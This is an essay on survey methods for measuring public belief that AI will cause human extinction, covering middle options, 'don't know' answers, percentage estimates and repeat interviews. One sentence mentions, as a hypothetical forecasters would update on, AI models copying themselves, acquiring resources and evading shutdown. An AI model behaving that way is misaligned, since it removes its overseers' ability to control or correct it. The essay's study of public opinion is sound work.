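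The 37% in the middle of Pew's poll may not be worried people who don't want to say so. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose a side, 55% gave the negative answer and 34% the positive one, compared with 52% and 9% in Pew's poll. If both questions had measured the same thing, most of the people in the middle would have chosen the positive side. But the questions differ, since it is easier to expect some good from AI than to be excited about it, so the comparison doesn't establish which way the middle group leans.

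People may choose a middle answer because they hold a moderate view, because they lean one way but don't make the effort to work out which, or because they have no opinion and would rather not admit it. *Middle alternatives revisited*, a study of British interviews from 2008, calls the last kind of answer a "hidden don't know". The wording "neither agree nor disagree" invites such answers because people without an opinion can truthfully choose it, whereas choosing "keep things as they are" means taking a position.

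To separate these people, *Middle alternatives revisited* used a follow-up question. Interviewers asked 3,113 people about either the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food, then asked anyone who answered "neither" whether they had no real opinion or one that was "right in the middle". The paper concludes that "neither" works as a way of saying "I don't know". An earlier study by Neil Malhotra and colleagues found that asking people in the middle which way they leaned did nothing to improve the measurement, so it is more useful to ask whether they have an opinion at all.

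Sturgis and Smith's questions about invented bills support the same conclusion. Between a fifth and a quarter of people chose "neither support nor oppose", although the bills had no contents to be neutral about.

Offering both a middle answer and "don't know" helps only a little in separating uncertainty from a middling view. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* reports an early survey of 2,000 Americans in which 28% neither supported nor opposed the development of AI and 9.5% said they didn't know. Some of the 28% had presumably considered the question and settled on a middle position, but it's impossible to tell how many without a follow-up question.

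The people who choose a middle option probably include fewer firm rejecters than uncertain people, because someone who is sure that AI won't cause extinction has no reason to choose it. Removing the option pushes uncertain people into the neighboring categories. YouGov's and Quinnipiac's scales of concern have no midpoint, which may increase the number of "somewhat concerned" answers.

### Telephone and web

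An interviewer can leave "don't know" off the list of answers but still record it when someone insists. As the market research magazine Quirk's points out, an online survey must either show the option or omit it, which is a problem for firms that want to compare new web results with old telephone ones.

Volunteered answers are useful even when there are few of them. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people saying "don't know" explained about half the variation in how confident the other respondents were. When more people said they didn't know, the rest tended to be less sure of their answers. If the same is true of AI, the people who gave YouGov an answer on extinction were probably less sure of it than those who answered about harms where only 8% were unsure. A web survey without a "don't know" option loses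 this signal, as the 10 skips in 19,240 show.

A live interviewer may also make people reluctant to admit ignorance. Between 20% and 40% of people gave Bishop's interviewers an opinion on invented or unknown laws, compared with 15% in the online version. But the online version also displayed an "unsure" option, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the interviewer and how much to the option. The same problem affects the comparison between the 2% and the 18% at the start of this section, as Quinnipiac is also the only one of Roser's five surveys done by telephone.

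Interviewers probably lead some people who would otherwise say "don't know" to give a mild answer, such as "somewhat" or "not so concerned". People who firmly reject the claim have an answer ready with or without an interviewer. If so, the mild categories in a telephone poll are the least trustworthy, although none of these experiments tested this on a question about AI.

### Telling ambivalence from indifference

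Someone who is strongly torn about AI and someone who doesn't care about it may both choose the middle of a scale from good to bad. Dreksler and colleagues found that many people in American and British surveys express both positive and negative feelings about AI. To record both, researchers have to ask about them separately.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, did so in a web survey of 2,519 Americans in October 2025. The table shows how risky and how beneficial respondents thought AI would be for society.

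| Answer | Risky for society | Beneficial for society |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Mostly not | 11.5% | 17.4% |
| Somewhat | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Mostly | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Very | 19.9% | 7.2% |

"Somewhat" was the most common answer to both questions, and half the sample chose it for benefits. Eom and colleagues interpret the many "somewhat beneficial" answers as a sign of ambivalence. The benefit question alone doesn't support that interpretation, because a person who finds AI somewhat beneficial and not at all risky isn't ambivalent.

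Mixed views of AI are far more common than indifference. About 86% of people thought AI at least somewhat risky and 75% thought it at least somewhat beneficial. Those shares add up to 161%, so at least 61% must have given both answers. At most 14% can have seen little risk and little benefit, because only 14% saw little risk.

The share of people with strongly mixed views, who saw both a lot of risk and a lot of benefit, could be anywhere from zero to 25.5%. Just under half chose "mostly" or "very" for risk and about a quarter did for benefit, but those could be entirely different people. The survey gives a firmer minimum for a milder kind of conflict. In another pair of questions, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% expected both.

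Researchers who have each person's pair of answers can do better than these limits. A common score in psychology is the average of the two ratings minus the gap between them. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who rates both risk and benefit at 5 scores 5, someone who rates both at 1 scores 1, and someone who rates one at 5 and the other at 1 scores minus 1. A single question running from "bad" to "good" would put the first two people at the same point.

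These questions concern AI in general. To detect ambivalence about the extinction claim itself, a survey would have to ask, in separate questions, how strong people find the reasons for and against believing it.

### A sequence of questions on extinction

Based on these findings, the questions below ask whether AI "will" cause extinction rather than whether it "could", and give a date so that everyone considers the same period.

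| Step | Who answers | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction before 2100? | Impossible, very unlikely, unlikely, as likely as not, likely, very likely, certain, don't know |
| 2 | Those who chose "as likely as not" or "don't know" | Which comes closest to your reason? | I have no real opinion; I see strong reasons on both sides; the evidence leaves the answer wide open; I think the chance is about half |
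| 3 | Those who chose "impossible" | Do you mean that there is no chance at all, or a chance too small to matter? | No chance; too small to matter; don't know |
| 4 | Everyone | How strong are the reasons for thinking it will happen? How strong are the reasons for thinking it won't? | Two separate ratings from 1 to 5, each with "don't know" |
| 5 | Everyone | Before today, how much had you thought about this? | A lot, a little, not at all |
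| 6 | Everyone | How sure are you of your first answer? How worried are you? How interested are you in AI? | A separate scale for each |

The bus driver can say "don't know" at step 1 and "no real opinion" at step 2. If he picks "unlikely" to be polite, steps 4 and 5 give him two more chances to show that he has little basis for that answer. The nurse might choose almost anything at step 1, depending on what she heard that morning, but she rates both sets of reasons highly at step 4. The engineer says the evidence leaves the answer wide open. If she had ticked "unlikely" instead, these questions might not show how wide her range is, and the pollster would need to ask her for a numerical range.

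The actuary, who estimates a 2% chance, chooses "very unlikely". The teacher chooses "impossible" and confirms at step 3 that he means no chance at all. Step 6 and a repeat interview would show whether his rejection is firm.

Step 5 serves as an opinion filter without excluding anybody. Putting it first might deter people who expect a hard quiz. Putting it after the main question may lead some to exaggerate how much they had thought, to match the answer they just gave. That exaggeration seems less harmful, because the pollster still has everyone's answer to the main question. The question about interest in AI comes last because of the effect Sturgis and Smith found when interviewers asked about interest first.

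Anyone who reports no real opinion at step 2 could be asked which way they lean. The pollster should publish those leanings separately from the main totals. Telephone interviewers would have to read "don't know" aloud with the other answers to keep their results comparable with the web version's. If a random quarter of the sample got step 1 without that option, the pollster could measure how many fewer people give an opinion on extinction when "don't know" is offered.

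Asking about an invented AI law later in the questionnaire would show how ready the same people are to make up an answer. This involves a small deception. When Sturgis and Smith asked about an invented bill, their interviewers explained the deception to people who had said they didn't know the bill, but not to those who had given an opinion on it, to spare them embarrassment.

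## What people mean when they give the risk as a percentage

The first question in that sequence offers words from "impossible" to "certain", which people use very differently. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls a podcast on which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, Khan put the chance at about 15%, in Karger's paraphrase. On a verbal scale, she might have chosen "unlikely", as might people whose estimates are thousands of times lower.

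Asking for a percentage can also reveal differences among people who would give the same verbal answer. In April 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction within fifty years, and 46% answered "not at all likely". That June it asked another sample for the percentage chance by 2100, and estimated from the answers that only 13% of Americans would choose exactly zero. The later deadline allows more time for a disaster, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Many people who say "not at all likely" probably have a small positive number in mind.

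A percentage is still vague if the question doesn't fix the event and the date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people in the AI industry use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe. Some mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters. The date matters as much as the event. Karger describes a study of 22 forecasters in which the sceptical group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of AI disasters, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population, the sceptics put the risk at 30% and the worried group at 40%. So although the sceptics came close to rejecting a claim about this century, most of them presumably wouldn't have rejected one about the next thousand years.

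### One survey with three different headlines

For its June 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities recruited 2,407 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and used a statistical model to estimate how the whole adult population would answer. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%.

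The mean is so much higher than the most common answer because nobody can answer below 0%, while worried people can answer as high as 100%. One person who answers 90% adds as much to the mean as ninety people who answer 1%. A campaigner could therefore report that Americans see a one-in-four chance of extinction, while an opponent could report that the most common answer is one in a hundred.

To know how many people reject the claim, one has to look at the bottom of the distribution, because neither of these figures measures rejection and the median doesn't either. Suppose ten people in every hundred changed their answer from 1% to zero. The share answering zero would rise from 13% to 23%, but the mean would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point and the median wouldn't move. If ten in every hundred went from 60% to 90% instead, the mean would rise by three points without any change among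 the people who think extinction unlikely. Rethink Priorities recommends publishing the whole distribution for much the same reason.

The estimate that 13% of people put the risk at exactly zero has a margin of error of roughly two points either way. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 7% saw no risk, but people could also call the risk "very small" or give no answer, so the two figures don't show that rejection has halved. The 2023 questionnaire also asked people about the statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and reading it may have raised some estimates.

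### The shortage of recent estimates

Few of the general public's percentage estimates of extinction risk date from 2025 or 2026. In November 2026, Kauk still cited the 2023 survey when writing about how widely these estimates vary.

Newer surveys come close to asking the general public for a percentage chance of extinction from AI. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, a less extreme event than extinction. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, collected percentages for extinction or severe disempowerment, but only from people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard. In the poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain reports, 27% said extinction from AI was likely, without giving a percentage.

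The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of these dangers, surveys about 300 Americans at a time, asking them to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share naming AI or something similar rose from 12% in April 2023 to 34% in 2026. The idea has evidently become more familiar, at least among people who take such surveys. But a person who thinks every kind of extinction almost impossible can still list AI. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in Britain in 2024 and estimated that 9% would name AI, but warned that the method couldn't show how likely people thought the danger was. It is therefore unknown whether the median American would still say 15%.

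### When 50% means "no idea"

In ordinary speech, "fifty-fifty" can mean that two outcomes are equally likely, or that the speaker has no idea. When people in 1990s surveys estimated the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many answered 50%. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) ran two studies to find out why. The excess of 50s appeared when people could write in any number, and vanished when they chose from a scale that displayed the possible answers. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that the open question had led some people to write "50" when they meant they didn't know.

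If pressed for a number, the bus driver from the earlier example might well write 50. The survey would then record him as 25 times as pessimistic as the actuary, who answered 2%. Answers like his also raise the average. Suppose a survey's mean is 26%, and ten in every hundred people wrote 50 to say that they had no idea. The mean among the other ninety would be about 23%. The distortion would be greater in a headline about how many people think extinction is at least as likely as not, because all ten would count towards that figure.

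Deleting the 50s would go too far, because someone who has weighed the arguments can also end up at 50%. *What can we learn from the fifties?* examines similar clusters of 50s in other surveys and calls only some of those answers uninformative. In *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) explore redistributing the surplus 50s among the other answers instead. That may suit an analyst who needs usable probabilities, but it's a poor way to measure uncertainty because it would give the bus driver an estimate he doesn't have.

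It's simpler to ask people what they mean by their percentage. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. A pollster could ask the same follow-up question of everyone who gives a percentage for AI risk, not only those who say 50.

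### When 0% or 1% means "very small"

An answer of zero is ambiguous too. One person thinks the chance is 0.2% and rounds it down, perhaps because the form accepts only whole numbers. Another wants to say the question is silly. A third has studied the subject and concluded that extinction from AI is impossible. An answer of 1% can come from the same range of people, since it's the smallest whole number someone can give without ruling anything out.

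Even experienced forecasters use zero loosely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, estimated the chance of extinction from several causes. Some of them, mostly superforecasters, answered exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* objects that nobody can be infinitely confident that extinction won't happen, and supposes that they meant a chance too small to write down. Surveys can define their percentages for respondents. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) told respondents that 0% meant they were certain something would never occur, and that 50% meant it was equally likely to occur or not.

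The institute also surveyed the public alongside the tournament, and the results suggest that a small percentage may mean very little. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute describe the respondents as college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The researchers then showed the same people about ten examples of known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths, while a risk of 1 in 30 million means fewer than 300.

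The researchers changed both the format of the answer and the examples beside it, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, or that the second figure is what the public really believes. People may favour whole numbers when they answer in percentages, and very low odds when they see a list of very rare events. When the researchers later removed the lowest examples from the list, several people picked the lowest number that remained. Karger isn't sure whether these people are bad at judging small probabilities or are just trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers are some evidence that they reject the claim, or nearly do, but almost no evidence about whether they'd put the chance at one in a thousand or one in a billion.

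Asking for frequencies helps with very small risks, but differing denominators can confuse people. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second risk is larger because 700 is the larger number. Using a fixed denominator ("how many chances in a million?") avoids this.

Pollsters can also check how a person uses small numbers by asking about risks whose probabilities are known. In the interview, Karger asks Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She starts below one in a million, moves to one in 70,000 after he tells her about lightning, and learns that the answer is around one in 50,000. Someone who gives 2% for both a fatal sting and extinction from AI is probably using "2%" to mean "tiny". The actuary would estimate the risk of a fatal sting roughly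 correctly, which would be a reason to take her 2% more literally.

### What a single number leaves out

People can pick 10% as idly as 50% or zero, though it looks more deliberate. The Existential Risk Observatory has also asked people for percentages. A reply posted under its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* says that many people "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk.

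The spread of answers across a sample measures how far people disagree with one another, not how unsure each person is. A country where everyone is certain of a different number would produce the same spread as one where everyone is guessing. Kauk's study of AI models shows that disagreement and individual uncertainty don't always change together. Newer models gave estimates closer to one another's than older models did, but the upper ends of their own 90% intervals were higher.

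A pollster can learn how unsure a person is by asking for the lowest and highest estimates the person finds plausible. The actuary might say 1% and 4%, and the engineer would say 0 and 50%. A request for a 90% interval, like Kauk's, is more precise but hard to answer for anyone who doesn't work with statistics. It might be easier to ask, "If you spent a year studying this, what are the lowest and highest numbers you could imagine ending up with?"

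A range doesn't show which estimates within it a person thinks are more likely to be right. To find out, the pollster can give each person twenty counters to distribute among boxes marked "0", "under 1%", "1 to 5%" and so on, with more counters in the boxes they think are more likely to contain the right estimate. If the engineer puts fifteen of her counters below 5% and one in the box that ends at 50%, she thinks a high risk is possible but unlikely. If she spreads them evenly, she has much more reason to be alarmed, although her range is the same.

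The bus driver might also spread his counters evenly, because he has no idea where to put them. To tell him apart from the engineer, researchers would need to ask a follow-up question about whether he has a real estimate or how much he had thought about the subject. They could also use a certainty scale, which the next section covers.

A narrow range of percentages shows that someone is confident, but not whether that confidence is justified. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that nobody can tell overconfident experts from those who know how much they know unless the experts state their confidence and someone compares it with what happens. That comparison is possible for weather forecasts but not for human extinction.

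### Two people at 10%

Suppose a pharmacist and a farmer both put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 10%. The pharmacist is sure the right figure lies between 8% and 12%. The farmer thinks it could be anything from 0% to 60%, with the low end much more likely, and gives 10% as his average.

Both think the danger depends on how hard advanced AI will be to control. The pharmacist puts the risk at 8% if control is easy, 10% if it's fairly hard and 12% if it's very hard, and gives those three possibilities weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. The farmer puts the risk at 0%, 20% and 60% in the same three cases, with weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. Multiplying each risk by its weight and adding the results gives 10% for both.

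Suppose a worrying research finding now appears. The farmer and the pharmacist agree that the finding was three times as likely if control is fairly hard as if it's easy, and nine times as likely if control is very hard. The farmer multiplies his weights of 70, 20 and 10 by 1, 3 and 9, which gives 70, 60 and 90. These add up to 220, so the very hard case now has 41% of the weight, up from 10%, and his average estimate rises to 30%. The pharmacist does the same calculation, and her estimate rises to 11%. The last column of the table shows the results for a reassuring finding, with the ratios reversed.

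| Person | Plausible range | Estimate now | After the worrying finding | After the reassuring finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 8% to 12% | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| Farmer | 0 to 60% | 10% | 30% | About 3% |

Both have reasoned correctly. The pharmacist barely changes her estimate because she thinks the difficulty of control makes little difference to the outcome. In terms of the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, the farmer's views make the worrying finding almost four times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, while the pharmacist's make it only 1.1 times as likely. If they had agreed on that ratio, their estimates would have moved by the same amount, whatever their ranges.

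If the pharmacist and the farmer had to bet today, they should accept the same odds. For that bet, some people are right to object that a probability needs no range because it already takes all of a person's doubt into account. But the farmer has far more reason to wait for the finding before he bets, and a pollster who interviews them both again next year should expect his answer to have changed more than hers. Such a change wouldn't necessarily mean that his first answer was a non-attitude.

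People with very low estimates can also be open to evidence. The sceptics in Karger's study of 22 forecasters put the risk at 0.1%, but said they would raise it to 1% if an independent body concluded that the most advanced AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. They thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030.

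## How firmly people hold their answers

Someone who is certain today that AI won't cause human extinction may be less certain next month, even if nothing has happened in between. Researchers can test this most directly by asking people how sure they are and then interviewing them again later. They have mostly done this with political and scientific facts, and found that many people who gave a wrong answer only weakly believed it.

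*Misinformed About the Affordable Care Act?* (Pasek, Sood and Krosnick, 2015) counted a wrong answer as a misperception only if the person was confident in it. The paper used two surveys of representative samples of American adults about the health care law known as Obamacare. Most people were unsure what the law contained, and confident wrong answers were far rarer than wrong answers overall. Misperceptions were most common where prominent people had repeatedly made false claims about the law.

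Surveys from 2010 and 2012 by an overlapping team show how much a certainty question can change a result. In *Americans' Attitudes Toward the Affordable Care Act*, Gross, Stark and colleagues asked people whether each of 18 provisions was in the law, then asked, "How sure are you about this?" They counted those who were "extremely" or "very" sure as certain. In 2012, 54% of people correctly said that the law didn't set up "death panels", committees that decide who gets medical care, but only 17% said so with certainty. Even on the best-known provision, which let people under 26 stay on their parents' insurance, 80% answered correctly but only 52% did so with certainty.

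Gross and colleagues ask everyone for a best guess and then set aside the guesses that people have little confidence in. They prefer this to offering a "don't know" option, which they think some people choose even when they have a view, while others who are only guessing don't choose it. But their method relies on people to report their own certainty accurately.

### Asking the same people twice

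Graham tested those reports by interviewing people again. He treats the belief a person states as their true belief plus an error. The true belief is roughly the average answer they would give if asked many times, and the error comes from what they happen to remember that day. Someone whose true belief is 80% may therefore say 100% in one interview.

If the errors in people's answers are random and unrelated from one interview to the next, the average second answer of everyone who first said 100% shows how strongly that group really believes the claim.

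Graham measures stability as the probability that a person, when asked again, gives to the answer they first chose. Someone who was 100% sure that a statement is false scores 0.9 if they are later 90% sure that it's false, and 0.4 if they are later 60% sure that it's true.

He compares the results with three types of answer. A blind guesser has nothing to go on and should average 0.5 on a question with two options. A firm believer should stay close to full certainty. A miseducated guesser falls in between, because what they remember favours one answer without settling the matter. For example, one Republican was 87% sure that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that a certificate would have ended the argument about his birthplace. A year later, the same person was 75% sure that Obama had released it.

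The table shows the five surveys, with sample sizes and dates from Graham (2022), *Abridged appendix to Measuring Misperceptions?*

| First interview | Second interview | Main subject | People at first | People who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | September 2018 | Spending on foreign aid | 2,916 | 1,749 |
| June 2019 | June 2020 | Political controversies | 1,242 | 466 |
| March 2020 | August 2020 | Political controversies | 939 | 420 |
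| December 2020 | December 2020 to January 2021 | Science and Covid-19 | 2,399 | 1,016 |
| April to May 2021 | May to June 2021 | Science and Covid-19 | 2,602 | 1,983 |

All five surveys used online volunteers, and between 24% and 62% of them didn't return for the second interview. People who return may be more careful than those who don't, which would make answers look steadier than they are in the whole population.

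### Certainty about right and wrong answers

In the follow-up survey, people who had been 100% certain of a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 0.95, while those who had been 100% certain of a wrong answer gave it about 0.75.

The foreign aid survey shows that people who say they are certain of an answer may not give it again. Graham asked people twice which of four items the federal government spent least on, so a person choosing at random would repeat their first answer 25% of the time. People who were right and people who were wrong were almost equally certain on average. Among those who were right, 51% of the least certain and 80% of the most certain gave the same answer again. Among those who were wrong, the figures were 46% and 43%, so their certainty was almost unrelated to whether they repeated their answer.

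In George Washington University's *Poll Respondents Lack Confidence in False Beliefs* (2022), Graham concludes that even the typical person who claims to be certain of a falsehood isn't deeply convinced of it. He adds that people with wild beliefs exist but are much less common than poll coverage tends to suggest.

An average of 0.75 doesn't show how many people are firmly convinced, though. Everyone in the group might believe the falsehood at about 75%, with nobody firmly convinced, or half might be completely convinced while the other half are guessing. A pollster who wants to count firm rejecters of the extinction claim therefore has to follow individuals as well as averages.

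The results also varied by question. People who denied that world temperatures had risen over the past century were at first about 81% sure on average. In the two follow-up surveys, they gave their original answer an average probability of only about 45% and 43%, so on average they now thought it more likely that temperatures had risen. Even those who had claimed complete certainty showed no real confidence the second time, and Graham concludes that blind guessing explains almost all of the denial on this question. He suggests that people might hold a different false belief about the climate more firmly, such as that humans haven't contributed to the warming.

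The steadiest false belief in the five surveys was that Donald Trump's administration had cut the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, before the pandemic. People who were certain of this when first asked gave it a probability of 0.86 the second time. Graham accepts that a reasonable reader could call that firm.

People can also be certain of a false claim that nobody has promoted. Some people were 100% certain that electrons are larger than atoms or that lasers work by focusing sound waves, and their answers were at least as stable as those of people who were certain that vaccines cause autism. So someone who is confidently wrong about AI may not have been misled by a campaign.

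### Rare answers and careless ones

One of Graham's questions asked whether Hillary Clinton had used a private email server for classified information, and about 94% of people correctly said that she had. The other 24 people were 70% sure on average that she hadn't, but a year later they gave that answer a probability of only 31%. The estimate is rough because the group was so small, but many of them had probably misread the question or clicked on the wrong answer.

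The same thing could affect the 7% who told Public First that there was no risk of AI destroying humanity. If 2% of the people who meant to give another answer chose "none" instead, they would account for almost two of the seven percentage points. A second interview would identify most of them, because few would make the same mistake twice.

Moderate certainty can also be misleading. In Graham's surveys, people who were barely sure of an answer tended to say so again, while those who were moderately sure more often switched to being moderately sure of the opposite answer. He found that people needed to be at least about 90% certain before their answer reflected even a modest degree of real belief, but many earlier studies had used a threshold equivalent to 75% or 80%. A pollster who counts everyone who is "fairly sure" that AI won't cause extinction will therefore probably include many people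 who might answer differently on another day.

### Teaching people to use the scale

Some of this instability comes from people using the scale differently. In the last two surveys, Graham gave a random half of the sample a short training exercise. They read about four imaginary people answering a question about the price of petrol, guessed how sure each one should be, and learned which guess was best and why. One lived in a city, had no car and knew nothing about petrol prices, so should have been 50% sure. Another had recently learned the answer and could be 99% sure.

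The exercise took most people little more than a minute. It raised the correlation between the first and second measurements of false beliefs by almost 40%, from 0.149 to 0.205. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the second set of answers followed the first perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship.) The gain was large for such a short exercise, but the correlation was still low.

An AI survey could use the same exercise and keep the examples about petrol prices, so people learn how to use the scale without being told what to think about AI. If the examples were about AI, the pollster would have to tell people how sure an imaginary person should be about extinction, which would influence their answers.

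### Other measures of strength

Researchers use "attitude strength" to mean several things, including how certain people are of their view, how important the issue is to them, and how much they know about it. If these were closely correlated, a pollster could ask about one and infer the rest.

*Attitude Constraint as a Function of Non-Affective Dimensions* (Smith, 1982) found that how important an issue is to people, how much information they have about it and how likely they are to change their minds are only loosely related. Interviewers for the 1982 General Social Survey, a large American study that uses a probability sample, asked people about abortion and the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional ban on sex discrimination. They also asked about these three things for each issue. The average correlation between the three measures was 0.29 for abortion and 0.17 for the amendment.

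The results on importance are especially relevant to rejection. Among people who called the amendment one of the most important issues, 73% said they were unlikely to change their opinion of it, compared with 46% of those who called it important and 34% of those who called it not very important. But the share was 60% among those who said it was not important at all. This last group wasn't especially uninformed or apathetic, so Smith suspected that many of them opposed the amendment and were using the question to say so again.

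People who think extinction from AI is nonsense might do the same. The teacher, who is certain it's impossible, would probably call it "not important at all". A pollster who took low importance as a sign of a weak opinion would then count one of the firmest opinions in the sample among the weakest.

Combining the measures worked better in Smith's study. Opinions on abortion and the amendment were clearly related among people who were well informed, held firm opinions and rated both issues as highly important. The opinions were unrelated among people who scored low on two of the three measures, which suggests that many of them had no developed view. A modest relationship reappeared among people who scored low on all three, which Smith thought might be a fluke.

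Strong attitudes are only a little more stable than weak ones. In a panel study from 1974 and 1975 that Graham cites, about 75% of people who considered an issue important gave the same answer both times, compared with 65% of those who didn't. Later studies found similarly weak or inconsistent links between strength and stability. In one, people's strongest attitudes to unemployment were less stable than their weakest attitudes to other issues. Another found a closer link for opinions about pizza than about any policy.

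### The mushiness index

In the early 1980s, the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich tried to combine several of these measures into one. According to a MediaPost column by a later head of his firm, Time magazine paid for a two-year project that produced the "mushiness index", four questions for telling firm public opinion from soft. Faunalytics' *Overcoming The Illusion Of Public Opinion* lists the questions: how much an issue affects people personally, whether they have enough information about it, how often they discuss it with family and friends, and how firm their position is.

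The index would help show how much weight to give the 45% of Americans who told YouGov in April that they were concerned about extinction, because it could help separate considered worries from guesses given out of politeness. Someone who never talks about AI, feels they know too little and expects to change their mind has a soft opinion, whatever answer they give.

The four-question score would work less well for people who reject the claim. The teacher doesn't think that extinction from AI will affect him and has no reason to discuss it at dinner, so he would score as mushy on two of the questions even though he has no doubts. For people like him, the question about firmness is more informative than the total score, and a second interview is better still.

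### Answers that express loyalty

As the experiments with small payments showed, people sometimes answer to support their party rather than to say what they believe. Researchers call this expressive responding. It is difficult to detect with repeat interviews because party loyalty is stable, so a person who answers out of loyalty both times looks the same as someone with a firm belief.

In Graham's two surveys on political controversies, people held more steadily to false answers that suited their party than to those that didn't. In the 2020 survey, people gave their first answer an average probability of 0.62 in the second interview if it suited their party and 0.42 if it didn't. Graham then used money to check how much of this came from people supporting their party rather than saying what they believed. People could enter a draw for up to $100 with a ticket that won if their answer was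 correct, or swap it for one with a fixed chance of winning, such as 80%. Someone who turns down the 80% ticket must think their answer has a better than 80% chance of being right.

With money at stake, the figures were 0.65 and 0.62, so most of the party gap disappeared. But false answers that suited a party were about as steady as before. Graham concludes that party loyalty mainly makes people exaggerate how sure they are of convenient truths, and does less to inflate their belief in convenient falsehoods.

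Pollsters can't check answers about extinction from AI this way. Political loyalty is also likely to affect those answers more than it used to, now that liberals are more concerned than conservatives. If rejecting the claim becomes a way to show that loyalty, people will repeat the answer reliably, and a two-interview survey will count some of them as firm rejecters. Asking about extinction before any question that mentions a party or politician might reduce the problem but wouldn't remove it.

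### Without an answer key

Graham could compare false beliefs with true ones, so he could say that the false ones were unsteady. If people who were right had wavered just as much, the scale might have been at fault. The extinction claim doesn't allow this comparison. Luskin and Sood (2018), in *The Waters of Casablanca*, argue that a claim can count as knowledge or misinformation only if it is plainly true or plainly false, and that the usual test is broad agreement among experts. They consider 60% or even 70% agreement too low but accept climate change, on which they put agreement above 98%. Researchers are nowhere near that level of agreement on extinction from AI.

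A pollster can still compare people's consistency with other benchmarks. One is perfect consistency, since a person with a completely firm view, measured without error, would give the same answer twice. Another is how consistently the same people answer factual questions about AI, such as whether prominent AI scientists signed a statement about extinction in 2023. If people who correctly say yes with full certainty later drop to 80%, the scale is unreliable, and the pollster shouldn't expect answers about extinction to be more consistent.

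A third comparison is with people who are certain that AI will cause extinction. They may hold their answer no more firmly than people who are certain it won't. A pollster who tests only one side's certainty will make that side look less firm, even if both sides are equally firm.

The side whose answers are less steady could still be right. In Graham's surveys, wrong answers were usually less steady than right ones, but on the question about the health agency's budget, the correct answer was the less steady one. People are also often steady about facts because they learned them at school or from the news, whereas nobody has learned whether AI will end the human race.

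People may also change their minds for good reasons between interviews. Someone who rejected the claim in August 2026 and had doubts in late September may have been following the news about Anthropic. Keeping the gap to a few weeks reduces this problem, and a third interview helps to measure it. If people are really changing their minds, their first and third answers should match less often than their first and second. If they are only making random errors, both pairs should match about equally often.

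A second interview wouldn't distinguish the actuary from the teacher either, since she could say both times that she is 98% sure AI won't cause extinction. Both interviews should therefore include the earlier questions about whether a person means there is no chance at all and what range of estimates they find plausible.

### A worked example with two interviews

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 adults and 160 say they are "not at all concerned" that AI will cause human extinction, the same 16% as in YouGov's poll. The pollster asks these 160 whether they think it will happen and how sure they are, then asks again a month later, and all 160 answer both times. The numbers are invented.

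| First interview | Second: certain it won't happen | Second: thinks it won't, less sure | Second: doesn't know, or thinks it might | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain it won't happen | 42 | 18 | 10 | 70 |
| Thinks it won't, less sure | 20 | 18 | 12 | 50 |
| Doesn't know, or thinks it might | 8 | 14 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 50 | 40 | 160 |

The totals are the same in both interviews, with 70 people certain each time that extinction won't happen, but only 42 people were certain both times. Two separate polls could therefore have made opinion look firmer than it was. The 42 firm rejecters make up 26% of those who weren't concerned and 4.2% of all adults interviewed.

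The headline figure of 16% was almost four times too high for two reasons. First, 40 of the 160 people it included were unconcerned about the claim but didn't reject it in the first interview. Second, many of those who did reject it weren't certain or didn't stay certain.

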